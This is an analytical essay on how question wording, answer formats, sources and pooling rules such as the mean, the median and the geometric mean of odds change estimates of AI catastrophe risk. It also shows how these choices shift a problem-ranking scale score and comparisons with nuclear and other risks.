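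The median for AI as a share of the median for all causes changed little with the format, from 40% in the first version to 50% in the second. People's sense of how AI compares with other threats may therefore be much steadier than their sense of how likely any of them is. That would make a comparison of AI with pandemics somewhat more reliable, provided both estimates came from the same kind of question, but it would not help an analyst compare AI with malaria.

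### Why the answers fell so far

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. At least three explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

A request for a percentage brings to mind whole numbers from 0 to 100, so someone who means 0.001% may round up to 1%. Rounding can't fully explain the answers, though, because the median answer for AI was 2%. The public's median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, also in the percentage format, so many of these respondents were willing to enter very small fractions of a percent.

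Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to move towards a number the person has just seen. titotal thinks this is the best explanation, and mentions an experiment in which people gave higher estimates of how many African countries belonged to the UN after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. Anchoring could lower estimates given as odds, which make people think of lotteries and lightning, and raise estimates given as percentages, because the percentages people see in everyday life are mostly between 1 and 100.

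It's also possible that many people have no particular number in mind and only want to say "unlikely". A commenter on the institute's announcement said that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low, while a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high, though they are the same probability. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) supports this, reporting that people generally see a risk of "5%" as smaller than a risk of "1 in 20". Someone who wants to sound equally unworried in both formats therefore has to give a lower probability when answering in odds. However, the finding is about how people react to numbers they are given, and it's hard to believe that this effect alone could produce a 600,000-fold drop.

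Modesty can have a similar effect, though knowing little about an event isn't a reason to think it fairly likely. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a major eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure of anything, so they say 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is too high by a factor of 700, or 5.7 points.

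If people are mostly choosing a number that sounds suitably small, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million measures what they believe, and neither does any average of the two.

Commenters on the announcement proposed two versions of the survey to separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format. One would keep percentages but show the rare examples, such as lightning (0.0003%) and the presidency (0.00001%). The other would use odds with more ordinary examples, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the percentage answers fell and the odds answers rose, the examples would be mainly responsible. One commenter offered a small bet that the examples mattered more, while another expected odds to produce low answers even with almost no examples.

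### Whether experts' answers have the same problem

The AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey also answered in percentages. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concedes that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to them, though their quantitative training might reduce it. Wording certainly affected their answers. They gave even odds of machines being able to do every task by 2047, but put the even-odds date for automating every occupation at 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

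Grace answers the objection in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why they would choose 5%. She also asks what the higher answers would mean if 5% really meant less than 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if opinions were common above 10% and near zero but rare in between. As of October 2025, she knew of only one observation of the effect. Even if the effect were widespread, someone would still have to show that the odds format gives more reliable answers.

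This reply deals well with rounding, but less well with the possibility that people say 5% to mean "unlikely", which is a natural use of the number. About 20% of Grace's respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability from 5% to just under 10%. In the worst case, where all of them gave 5% and meant zero, the median would fall below 5%, but the mean would fall only from 9% to about 8%, which lowers the score by 0.1. Most of the mean comes from people who gave much higher numbers, and they almost certainly did not mean one in a million.

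Grace also argues that people who have thought more about AI's social effects should already have come across other rare events, and would have lowered their estimates if comparisons like these had a lasting effect. Instead, they give similar or somewhat higher numbers. But they have also had more time to hear other people's percentages. titotal describes how one prominent thinker's rough 5% could become the moderate position in a community because everyone asked later has already heard it.

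An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised everyone there. The employee expected it to be smaller among the tournament's experts, who mostly had settled views beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are more used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, both groups would be less affected than the public, but their scores for AI extinction would fall from 13.2 and 15.0 to about 7.

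The superforecasters' individual answers suggest that their estimates are unlikely to drop that much. At least a tenth of the 88 who estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 answered below David Thorstad's 0.00002%, and some entered exactly zero. Answering in percentages evidently didn't stop them from giving tiny numbers. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 0.1% and near certainty, so their answers are weaker evidence against such a drop.

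No one appears to have published a replication with experts or superforecasters. After the tournament, the institute listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among its research aims in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. In late 2025 a researcher on its expert panel said that the panel's surveys included tests of framing and that results would follow.

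Until then, an analyst can calculate how much this doubt should change the score. If you start from 5% and think there's an even chance that the percentage format has inflated a true figure close to zero, the average is 2.5% and the score drops by 0.6. If you are 90% sure of the inflation, the average is 0.5% and the score drops by two points. To end up near the public's 3.0, you would have to be almost certain that the odds version is right, and one experiment on college graduates is far too little evidence for that.

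### Answers that must add up to 100%

Some surveys list several outcomes and ask people to divide 100% among them. In Grace's five-outcome question, someone who thinks the worst outcome has a one in a million chance must enter 0.0001% for it and make the other four add up to 99.9999%. Few people will do this, and most will probably enter 0% or 1% instead. An answer of 1% gives a score of 14, but 0% gives no score because zero has no logarithm.

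Rounding answers to 0% or 1% can greatly inflate the score from a group of sceptics, but it has little effect on the score from a mixed group. Suppose every sceptic believes the probability is 0.001%, and half enter 0% while the other half enter 1%. Their mean is 0.5%, which is 500 times too high and adds 5.4 points to the score. In a mixed group, rounding up to 1% still raises each answer, and therefore the mean, by at most one percentage point. Subtracting a full percentage point from Grace's 9% would lower the score by only 0.1.

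The boxes could also distort answers if respondents start from an even split, with 20% in each, and don't move far enough from it. Grace's results show no obvious inflation from this. The mean for "extremely bad" was lower than the means for all three questions that asked about extinction or disempowerment alone, and 36% of respondents were willing to put zero on at least one of the two extremes.

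The 100 points in the MIT Delphi study cause the same problem, because an expert who uses only whole points can't express a probability between zero and 1%. It would be better to ask about the rare outcome separately, perhaps by first asking whether its chance is above or below 1%, then 0.1%, and so on.

### A forecast about the panel, reported as a forecast about AI

The clearest case of a reported answer not matching the question is in the first report from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, published in November 2025. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, then asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The report says the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress, although the survey didn't ask for the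 chance of either.

A forum user noticed the discrepancy, and titotal worked through the consequences and took them up with the institute. Let r be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share that would choose it if it isn't. The share the expert should predict is:

v = ra + (1 − r)b

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it if progress is slower. The share they predict will choose "rapid" is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, more than double their own probability. The two numbers would be the same if the expert expected every panellist to judge correctly. The predicted share could be lower than the expert's own probability if they expected the panel to miss rapid progress when it happens.

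Nobody can convert the published 23% back into a probability without knowing a and b, which the survey didn't collect. Some experts may also have misread the question. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and one superforecaster admitted mistaking the question for one about the probability of each scenario.

The institute corrected the report and its public summary, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but the institute can count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them best. They also said that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. Both points are reasonable, but also asking experts for their own probability would have avoided the problem.

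The effect on a scale score is modest. The panel later forecast a 10% risk if progress is rapid and a 2% risk otherwise. With those forecasts, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives a total risk of 3.8%. A 10% chance gives 2.8%, which lowers the score by 0.3 points.

### Checks on the question behind a number

1. What answers could people give? In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the lowest option was "Under 5%", with the label "very unlikely or impossible". Someone at 4%, for a score of 15.2, and someone at one in a million, for a score of 6, would have ticked the same box. Verbal scales are harder still to use. When Rethink Priorities asked the public in 2023 about AI causing extinction within ten years, 66% chose "not at all likely", which could mean almost any small number.
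2. What numbers did people see first? Lightning strikes may pull answers down, and other experts' estimates may pull them either way. The tournament gave its participants earlier expert estimates where there were any.
3. Could people enter zero or a fraction of a percent, and what did the instructions say zero meant? *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI will have experiences, told respondents that 0% meant they were certain something would never occur. A careful person who thinks an event has a 0.01% chance would avoid zero under that instruction, and might enter 1% instead.
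4. Did the question ask about the world or about other people's views? The 2022 tournament asked for both, but separately, so its 3% for AI extinction is what the median expert believed and not what the expert thought others would say.

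## Means, medians and other ways to combine estimates

The score formula takes only one probability, so an analyst with several comparable answers has to reduce them to a single number. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean of their answers gives a score of 16.2, and the median gives 14.0.

When people argue about which average to use, one side is often asking what a single person should do with their own uncertainty about the risk, while the other is asking what to make of several people who disagree.

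### One person's uncertainty

Suppose a game pays you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. You are playing on one of two identical-looking machines, and you have no idea which. You win 1% of the time on one and 49% of the time on the other. By the law of total probability, your chance of winning is ½ × 1% + ½ × 49%, or 25%. You gain 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20, or $5 a game on average, so you should play.

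The same reasoning applies to AI risk, so a person unsure of the true risk should enter the mean of their own distribution in the score formula. Any other average would misstate the expected loss, just as a player who used a figure below 25% might turn down a good bet.

### Five people who disagree

Combining several people's answers is hard because they may know different things, share the same mistakes, or have copied one another. In principle, the analyst should treat the answers as evidence about the risk, estimate how likely this exact set of answers would be if a catastrophe were coming and how likely if it weren't, and then apply Bayes' rule. Nobody can do that calculation for AI risk, so people use simple pooling rules.

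Three of these rules are the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, the median, and the trimmed mean, which leaves out some of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest.

The other two rules multiply. With n people, the geometric mean of probabilities is the nth root of the product:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

To take the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and takes the nth root of the product of the n odds. If the result is o, the pooled probability is o ÷ (1 + o). In the example, the odds are about 0.000001, 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0041, which converts to a probability of 0.41%.

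| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Scale score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 16.2 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest answers | 3.7% | 15.1 |
| Median | 1% | 14.0 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.41% | 13.2 |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.35% | 13.1 |

The rules for combining estimates differ by up to 3.1 points on the same data. The mean depends almost entirely on the two highest answers. The 50% answer contributes ten of the mean's 12.2 percentage points, and the two lowest answers together contribute 0.02. The geometric means depend on the ratios between answers, so the 0.0001% answer lowers them a lot.

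### Averaging scores is a choice of rule

An organisation might ask five members of staff to score AI and then average their scores. This looks neutral, but it is the same as taking the geometric mean of their probabilities:

average score = [(18 + 2 log₁₀ p₁) + … + (18 + 2 log₁₀ pₙ)] ÷ n = 18 + 2 × (log₁₀ p₁ + … + log₁₀ pₙ) ÷ n

= 18 + 2 log₁₀[(p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)]

The five people's scores are 6, 12, 14, 16 and 17.4. Their average is 13.1, the figure in the last row of the table. Finding the score of the mean probability requires averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The order doesn't matter for the median of an odd number of people, because taking logarithms doesn't change who is in the middle.

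The geometric mean of probabilities would be an odd rule to choose deliberately, because its results don't add up to 100%. In this example, it gives 0.35% for a catastrophe and 85.1% for no catastrophe, leaving 14.6% unaccounted for. Dividing each figure by their total fixes this and gives the geometric mean of odds, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.41%. The two rules give similar results when the probabilities are small.

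### When somebody answers zero

If the person with the lowest estimate had said 0% instead of 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean would still be 12.2%, and the median and trimmed mean would not change at all. Both geometric means would be zero, whatever the other four people said, and zero has no scale score. An answer of 100% would likewise make the geometric mean of odds 100%. If one person said 0% and another said 100%, the geometric mean of odds would be undefined.

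*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) avoids this by restricting geometric pooling to people who give every possible outcome a nonzero probability. Surveys do contain zeros, so analysts usually replace them with a small number. Replacing the zero with 1% gives a geometric mean of odds of 2.5% and a score of 14.8. Replacing it with one in a quadrillion gives a score of 9.6. People have made both substitutions when working with AI risk estimates, though the second was only for drawing a graph. The analyst's guess about what one person meant by "0%" therefore changes the score by more than five points.

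Low answers that aren't zero have a milder version of the same effect. When the probabilities are small, each tenfold cut in one person's estimate lowers the score from the geometric mean by 2 ÷ n points, where n is the number of people, with no limit on how far the score can fall. The arithmetic mean can't fall below what the other people's answers contribute.

The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. If one person in a group of 100 answers 100% as a joke, the mean is at least 1% and the score is at least 14, even if the other 99 are experts who all say one in a billion.

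### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who studies forecasting, has made the best-known case for using the geometric mean of odds by default. He imagines an outsider who gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with special information. If the insider says 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is 5.05%. If the insider says 1 in 10,000, it is 5.005%, so a tenfold difference in the insider's estimate barely changes the mean. The geometric mean of odds is 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

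A critic replied that the example also assumes the analyst knows one person is better informed, in which case that person should get more weight under any rule. Sevilla thinks the example works even if the two are equally knowledgeable, because ignoring an extreme answer still discards information.

His more theoretical argument is based on a property called external Bayesianity. When everyone in a group learns the same new fact, they could update their individual estimates and then pool them, or pool first and update the result. A pooling method has this property if both orders give the same number.

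For example, suppose two people put the risk at 1% and 10%, and then both learn something four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. Updating multiplies each person's odds by four. The geometric mean of their odds also rises by a factor of four, from 0.0335 to 0.134, so they get the same result whether they pool or update first. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 18.9% if they pool first and 17.3% if they update first. Dietrich and List point out that when the order matters, someone could manipulate the group's estimate by choosing when to reveal a piece of evidence.

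The arithmetic mean fails this test only if the analyst keeps the weights on the two forecasters fixed. The person who said 10% was less surprised by the new fact, so the evidence should also raise that person's credibility. If the analyst adjusts the weights by how strongly each person expected the evidence, the weight on the 10% forecaster rises from 50% to about 56%, and the arithmetic mean after updating becomes 18.9%.

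Dietrich and List argue for geometric pooling only when the group's members have the same information and interpret it differently. If each person has private evidence, they recommend multiplying, because the group then knows more than any member. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simple case. Two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and both end at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against, which makes 9 to 1 in total, so the right answer is 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Every rule in the table would give 25% in both cases.

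AI forecasters are closer to the first kind of group. Participants in the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe spent four months sharing their arguments with one another. Multiplying the five forecasters' odds as if each had started from even odds and had private evidence would put the risk at about one in a trillion. It's hard to believe that any of them has private evidence strong enough to support such a low estimate.

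### The case for the arithmetic mean

*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that geometric pooling of odds gives inconsistent answers about related events. Suppose three experts consider three possibilities, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different possibility and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives each possibility 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% instead of 100%.

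This matters for scale scores because analysts often add up separate outcomes. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction at 10% and permanent disempowerment at 1%, and another gives the reverse. Both put the chance of one or the other at 11%. If the analyst pools each outcome separately with the geometric mean of odds, each comes to 3.2%, for a total of 6.5%. Adding each forecaster's numbers before pooling gives 11% instead, which changes the score by 0.5 points. The arithmetic mean gives 11% either way.

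Defenders of geometric pooling reply that the analyst should pool the probabilities of all the outcomes and rescale the results to add up to 100%, which is how Dietrich and List define the rule. But the pooled chance of extinction can then depend on how finely the survey divides the other outcomes. Dietrich and List report a theorem that makes this hard to avoid. If there are more than two possible outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that preserve unanimous opinions and base the pooled probability of each event solely on people's probabilities for that event.

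They don't consider that decisive. They think the theorem justifies the arithmetic mean as a fair way to represent a group, but not as the best way to reach the truth. There is no obvious reason to calculate the group's probability of "snow or wind" without using its members' separate probabilities for snow and for wind.

For decisions, Toby Ord's argument in reply to Sevilla may be more persuasive. Suppose you can choose between a certain prize worth 10 and a gamble on a prize worth 500, and two experts put the probability of winning the gamble at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, more than the certain prize. The geometric mean of odds is about 1%, which makes the gamble worth about 5, less than the certain prize. Now suppose the second expert says 0.0000001% and the prize is 500,000. Ord called it crazy that the geometric mean still makes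 the gamble worth only about 5, even though one of the two experts thinks you have a 10% chance of winning 500,000.

Ord advises working out the quantity that matters under each estimate and averaging at the end, so taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities isn't always right. Suppose two experts put an institution's yearly chance of collapse at 10% and 0.1%. The mean is about 5%, which implies that the institution will last about 20 years. But one expert expects it to last 10 years and the other 1,000, which average to 505. For a scale score, the quantity that matters is the expected loss. Because this is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, the analyst can average the probabilities after converting them all to the same outcome and date.

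Sevilla accepted part of this. He now recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds for combining forecasts from people who have each weighed everything they know. AI forecasters could fit either case. They have usually considered other people's views, but after months of debate they still disagree about how the world works. Their estimates therefore look more like the results of rival models than like noisy estimates of the same quantity.

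If we treat the five forecasters' estimates as rival hypotheses, the arithmetic mean gives each a one in five chance of being right. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.41%, only slightly more than the 0.37% we get by splitting all the weight equally among the three lowest forecasters. Raising that 0.37% to 0.41% takes less than a one in a thousand chance that the person who said 50% is right, even with no weight on the person who said 10%. An analyst who prefers the lower figure should be able to explain why those two deserve so little weight.

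There may be a good reason for one estimate to be far from the others. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would justify spending your savings on tickets. Another commenter describes ten people estimating the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine consider only the sequence's length and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the Covid virus, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are identical in both examples, but the highest one should be ignored for the lottery and is the only one worth using for the virus.

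A rule that takes only a list of probabilities cannot distinguish these cases. Ord gives an even simpler demonstration. You deal a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each tells you that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can be holding the king, so the third player is certain to win, but every average of 50% and 50% is 50%.

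### Medians and trimmed means

Sevilla suggests the median when some answers are likely to be badly calibrated and the analyst can't identify and remove them. A single unserious answer can't move the median far in either direction, and neither can the way answers of zero are interpreted. Most surveys of AI risk also report the median first.

The median is robust because it doesn't depend on how far the other estimates are from the middle one. In the five-person example, it would still be 1% if the top two forecasters had said 1.1% and 1.2%, or if they had both said 99%. The expected loss under equal weights would be about 0.7% in the first case and 40% in the second. A median can therefore describe a typical opinion well and still be a poor estimate of the expected loss.

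A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median, and the analyst has to decide how much to trim. Removing one answer from each end of the five gives 3.7%, while removing two from each end gives the median. To estimate nuclear risk, the forecasting group Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest of seven forecasts and took the geometric mean of the rest. Trimming makes most sense when the extremes are probably errors, but in AI risk, the people at both extremes have often thought about the question longer than those in the middle.

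### What resolved forecasts show

Forecasters can test pooling rules on questions whose answers they now know. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues combined the forecasts of 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A reader of Sevilla's article ran a similar test on 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The results below use a logarithmic score that penalises confident mistakes heavily, so lower is better:

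| Pooling rule | All forecasts weighted equally | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.438 | 0.392 |

The geometric mean of odds did best in both columns. But moving from equal weights to recent forecasts helped each averaging rule more than switching from the worst rule to the best did.

The geometric mean may have done better partly because it usually gives answers closer to 0% or 100% than the arithmetic mean does. The Metaculus crowd was underconfident for years, so any method that pushed its forecasts towards those extremes would have improved them. Sevilla checked this by "extremizing" both averages, which means raising the pooled odds to a power chosen to give the best results. The geometric mean kept a small lead on the logarithmic score, and the two tied on another measure.

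Extremizing is risky with rare events. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 1.5 improved the geometric mean and a power of 2.5 made it worse. Applied to the five AI forecasters, those powers would lower the score from 13.2 to 10.8 and 6.1, respectively. Forecasters can learn the right power only from a group's past results, and no group has any for existential catastrophes.

None of this evidence covers probabilities below 1%, such as 0.1% or 0.0001%. The Metaculus test used probabilities from 1% to 99%. An older experiment with 100 general knowledge questions found the two means about equally accurate, but people's answers fell between 5% and 95%. The rules differ most outside those ranges, where many estimates of AI risk lie.

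Outcomes can't settle the choice between 12.2% and 0.41%, because there is only one question about AI catastrophe. With 100 independent questions like it, the choice would be easy, since we would expect about 12 catastrophes if the first estimate were right and probably none if the second were. Anyone alive to check the forecasts will also have seen no extinction, which always favours the lower number. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, there is no good data on long-range forecasters, and none of the aggregate forecasts of existential risk looks reliable.

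### An attempt to dissolve the risk

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow argued that people had overestimated AI risk because they ignored the spread in their own opinions. Froolow was entering a contest in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. Froolow asked 42 readers of a blog and two forums to estimate the probability of each step in a chain like Joe Carlsmith's, except that this one assumed people would build advanced AI. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

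Froolow then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together to get one possible level of risk. About half of the 5,000 runs gave a risk below 3%. A single low answer anywhere in the chain makes the product low, because no other answer can exceed 100%. The geometric mean of odds across all the runs was 1.6%, for a score of 14.4, and Froolow presented this as the best estimate of the risk.

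The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no sign of aliens. Suppose God flips a coin and makes either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so finding none would be neither surprising nor a paradox.

The comparison with AI fails because the uncertain quantity is a probability instead of a number of civilisations. If a coin flip decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the risk before the flip is 18%. Half of the possible worlds are fairly safe, but the expected loss also includes the other half. The arithmetic mean of Froolow's runs was 9.65%, which gives a score of 16.0.

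The simulation's results rule out 1.6% as the overall probability. In 7.6% of the runs, the risk was above 35%. Even if every other run had no risk, the overall probability would be at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%.

Mixing different people's answers also lowered the mean. If one person gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%, their own totals are one in a million and 94%, for a mean of 47%. Choosing between their answers at random for each step gives a mean of (0.545)⁶, or 2.6%, because most runs combine answers from both people. In Froolow's survey, multiplying each person's own answers gave a mean of 17.3%, nearly twice the figure from the simulation. Froolow accepted that correlated answers were a weakness of the method.

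Froolow was mainly interested in the shape of the distribution, and that part of the argument still holds. Suppose houses wired by a certain electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year and all other houses have a 1% chance. A homeowner who learns this should find out who wired their house before doing anything else. For the same reason, research that could show whether AI is in the safe or the dangerous category may be very valuable, but until someone does it, the expected loss depends on the mean.

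### Spreads in the tournament data

Real forecasters disagree even more than the five people in the example. Analysing individual answers from the 2022 tournament, titotal found that the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. That is eleven factors of ten, or 22 points on the scale score, which is more than the entire 80,000 Hours rubric covers.

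The AI experts' estimates were closer together for 2100, apart from two outliers, but their estimates for extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. Estimates for 2100 from a group of 15 experts on existential risk in general mostly fell within one or two orders of magnitude. Superforecasters also disagreed less about nuclear extinction than about AI extinction. The groups' medians were much closer together than the individual estimates within each group. For AI extinction by 2100, the AI experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters'.

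Another analysis of the same data combined the superforecasters and the AI experts, about 117 people in all. Seven of them had answered exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, for scores of 6.0 and 17.1. The seven zeros make the geometric mean of the full group zero. Replacing them with one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million lowers the score of the geometric mean by about 1.1 points.

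There is a rough way to predict how much the choice of rule will matter. Take the logarithm of each person's probability, in base ten, and let σ be the standard deviation of the results. If the logarithms follow a bell curve and nearly all the probabilities are well below 100%, the score from the arithmetic mean is higher than the score from the median or a geometric mean by about:

2.3 × σ²

The gap is 0.6 points when σ is 0.5, which puts about two thirds of people within a factor of three of the middle. It is 2.3 points when σ is 1, which puts about two thirds within a factor of ten. The formula overstates the gap for much wider spreads because no one can answer more than 100%.

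## How each choice changes the score and the ranking

Eight estimates from the earlier sections cover most of the range that an analyst is likely to meet. The formula S = 18 + 2 log₁₀(p), which treats each outcome as a total loss of the future's value, gives these scores:

| Probability | Who gave it | Outcome | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002% | Thorstad, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 4.6 |
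| 0.12% | Median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration | Extinction or lasting collapse from AI | 2100 | 12.2 |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 13.2 |
| 3% | Median AI expert in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 15.0 |
| 5% | Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | Within 100 years | 15.4 |
| 14.4% | Mean of the same researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | Within 100 years | 16.3 |
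| 25% | Median attendee of the 2026 summit | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 16.8 |
| 34% | Mean of the same attendees | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 17.1 |

The scores span 12.5 points, or 4.9 without Thorstad's. Only the superforecasters and the tournament's AI experts were separate groups answering the same question, so their 1.8-point gap is the only one in the table due purely to who answered.

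### Which choices move the score most

The next table compares the main choices, with an ordinary case and a large one for each. All the cases come from earlier sections.

| Choice | Ordinary case | Points | Large case | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Superforecasters or AI experts, on the same question | 1.8 | Thorstad or Soares, on the same report | 13.2 |
| Pooling rule | Median or mean of the AI researchers' answers | 0.9 | Geometric or arithmetic mean of five answers from 0.0001% to 50% | 3.1 |
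| Outcome | Extinction alone or any AI takeover, if a quarter of takeovers cause extinction | 1.2 | The same, if a tenth of takeovers cause extinction | 2.0 |
| Baseline | Expected efforts remove half of the risk | 0.6 | They remove 58%, the largest of the cuts worked out from the MIT study | 0.8 |
| Response bias | Worried people are 1.5 times as likely to answer | 0.2 | They are three times as likely | 0.55 |

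The choice of source has the largest effect in both columns, but the order of the other choices can change. The pooling rule matters more than the choice of outcome only when people's estimates differ by several factors of ten. The baseline could matter far more for an optimist who expects developers to remove 99% of the risk, since a reduction that large changes the score by four points.

Two other choices are harder to rank. Moving the deadline from 2050 to 2100 adds 2.2 points to the superforecasters' score for extinction but only 0.9 to the AI experts'. Asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the public's score by 11.6 points, more than any choice in the table except the one between Thorstad and Soares. Its effect on the experts' and superforecasters' scores is unknown.

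Small choices in the same direction add up. Suppose one analyst starts with the AI researchers' median of 5%, lowers it to 2% because they suspect worried people were more likely to reply, and counts only a quarter of that as extinction. The result is 0.5%, which scores 13.4. Another analyst takes the same researchers' mean, 14.4%, and doubles it to estimate the probability without intervention. The result is 28.8%, which scores 16.9. The scores differ by 3.5 points, even though both analysts used the same survey and no single adjustment changed either score by more than 1.2 points.

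Some choices affect scores more than rankings. If a different baseline doubles the probability of both an AI catastrophe and a deadly pandemic, each gains 0.6 points and the gap between them stays the same. Both still rise relative to malaria, whose score doesn't depend on a probability of catastrophe.

### How far the probability can fall before AI loses its place

Suppose an analyst puts the risk from AI at 10%, which gives a scale score of 16, and adds 6 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. (A solvability score of 4 means that doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem.) AI's total is 26, compared with 24 for a rival problem.

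AI leads the other problem by two points, which represent a factor of ten. If the probability falls from 10% to 1%, AI's scale score drops by two points to 14 and the problems tie. If it falls below 1%, the other problem ranks higher.

The same reasoning works for any lead. Let L be AI's lead, p the current probability and p* the probability at which the two problems tie. The change in the scale score has to cancel the lead:

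2 log₁₀(p* ÷ p) = −L

p* = p × 10^(−L ÷ 2)

For every two points by which AI leads a rival, the probability can fall by a factor of ten before the order changes. The probability has less room to rise, because it can't exceed 100%. If an AI catastrophe were certain, AI would score 18 for scale and 28 in total, so a rival scoring above 28 stays ahead at any probability.

With the rival at 24, AI ranks ahead under five of the eight estimates in the first table and behind under the other three. Most of the gaps are small: the superforecasters' 0.38% puts AI 0.8 points behind, and the AI experts' 3% puts it one point ahead. Only Thorstad's estimate produces a gap of four or more, the size that 80,000 Hours treats as grounds for reasonable confidence. 80,000 Hours' scores also imply that working on some problems is 10,000 times more effective than working on others, but it doesn't believe the real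 differences are that large, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

The other two factors can move the break-even point as much as the probability does. The 6 for neglectedness matches the roughly 1,000 people who research AI alignment and control. But 80,000 Hours also puts spending on that work at about $1 billion, which scores 4, and its rubric uses the lower score when headcount and spending give different scores. AI's total then falls to 24, and it needs the full 10% probability of catastrophe to tie with the rival.

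### Taking both risks from the same source

An analyst who ranks AI against another danger to humanity's survival needs a probability for each. Taking each probability from the best authority on that danger can produce a gap between the two that neither authority believes in.

In a summary of the 2022 tournament's nuclear results, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster put nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.074%, and the median nuclear expert put it at 0.55%. (An unofficial analysis of the same data gives the nuclear experts 3%, but 0.55% is the institute's own figure.) The possible comparisons with AI are:

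| Whose estimates | AI | Nuclear war | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters for both | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Each field's own experts | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| AI experts for AI, superforecasters for nuclear war | 3% | 0.074% | 41 | 3.2 |
| Superforecasters for AI, nuclear experts for nuclear war | 0.38% | 0.55% | 0.7 | −0.3 |

In the first two rows, AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Using the experts' estimate for AI and the superforecasters' for nuclear war raises that to 41 times, and the reverse puts nuclear war ahead. The superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts for both risks, by a factor of about eight for AI and seven for nuclear war. This difference cancels out when the same group supplies both estimates, but an analyst who mixes the groups can mistake it for a difference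 between the risks.

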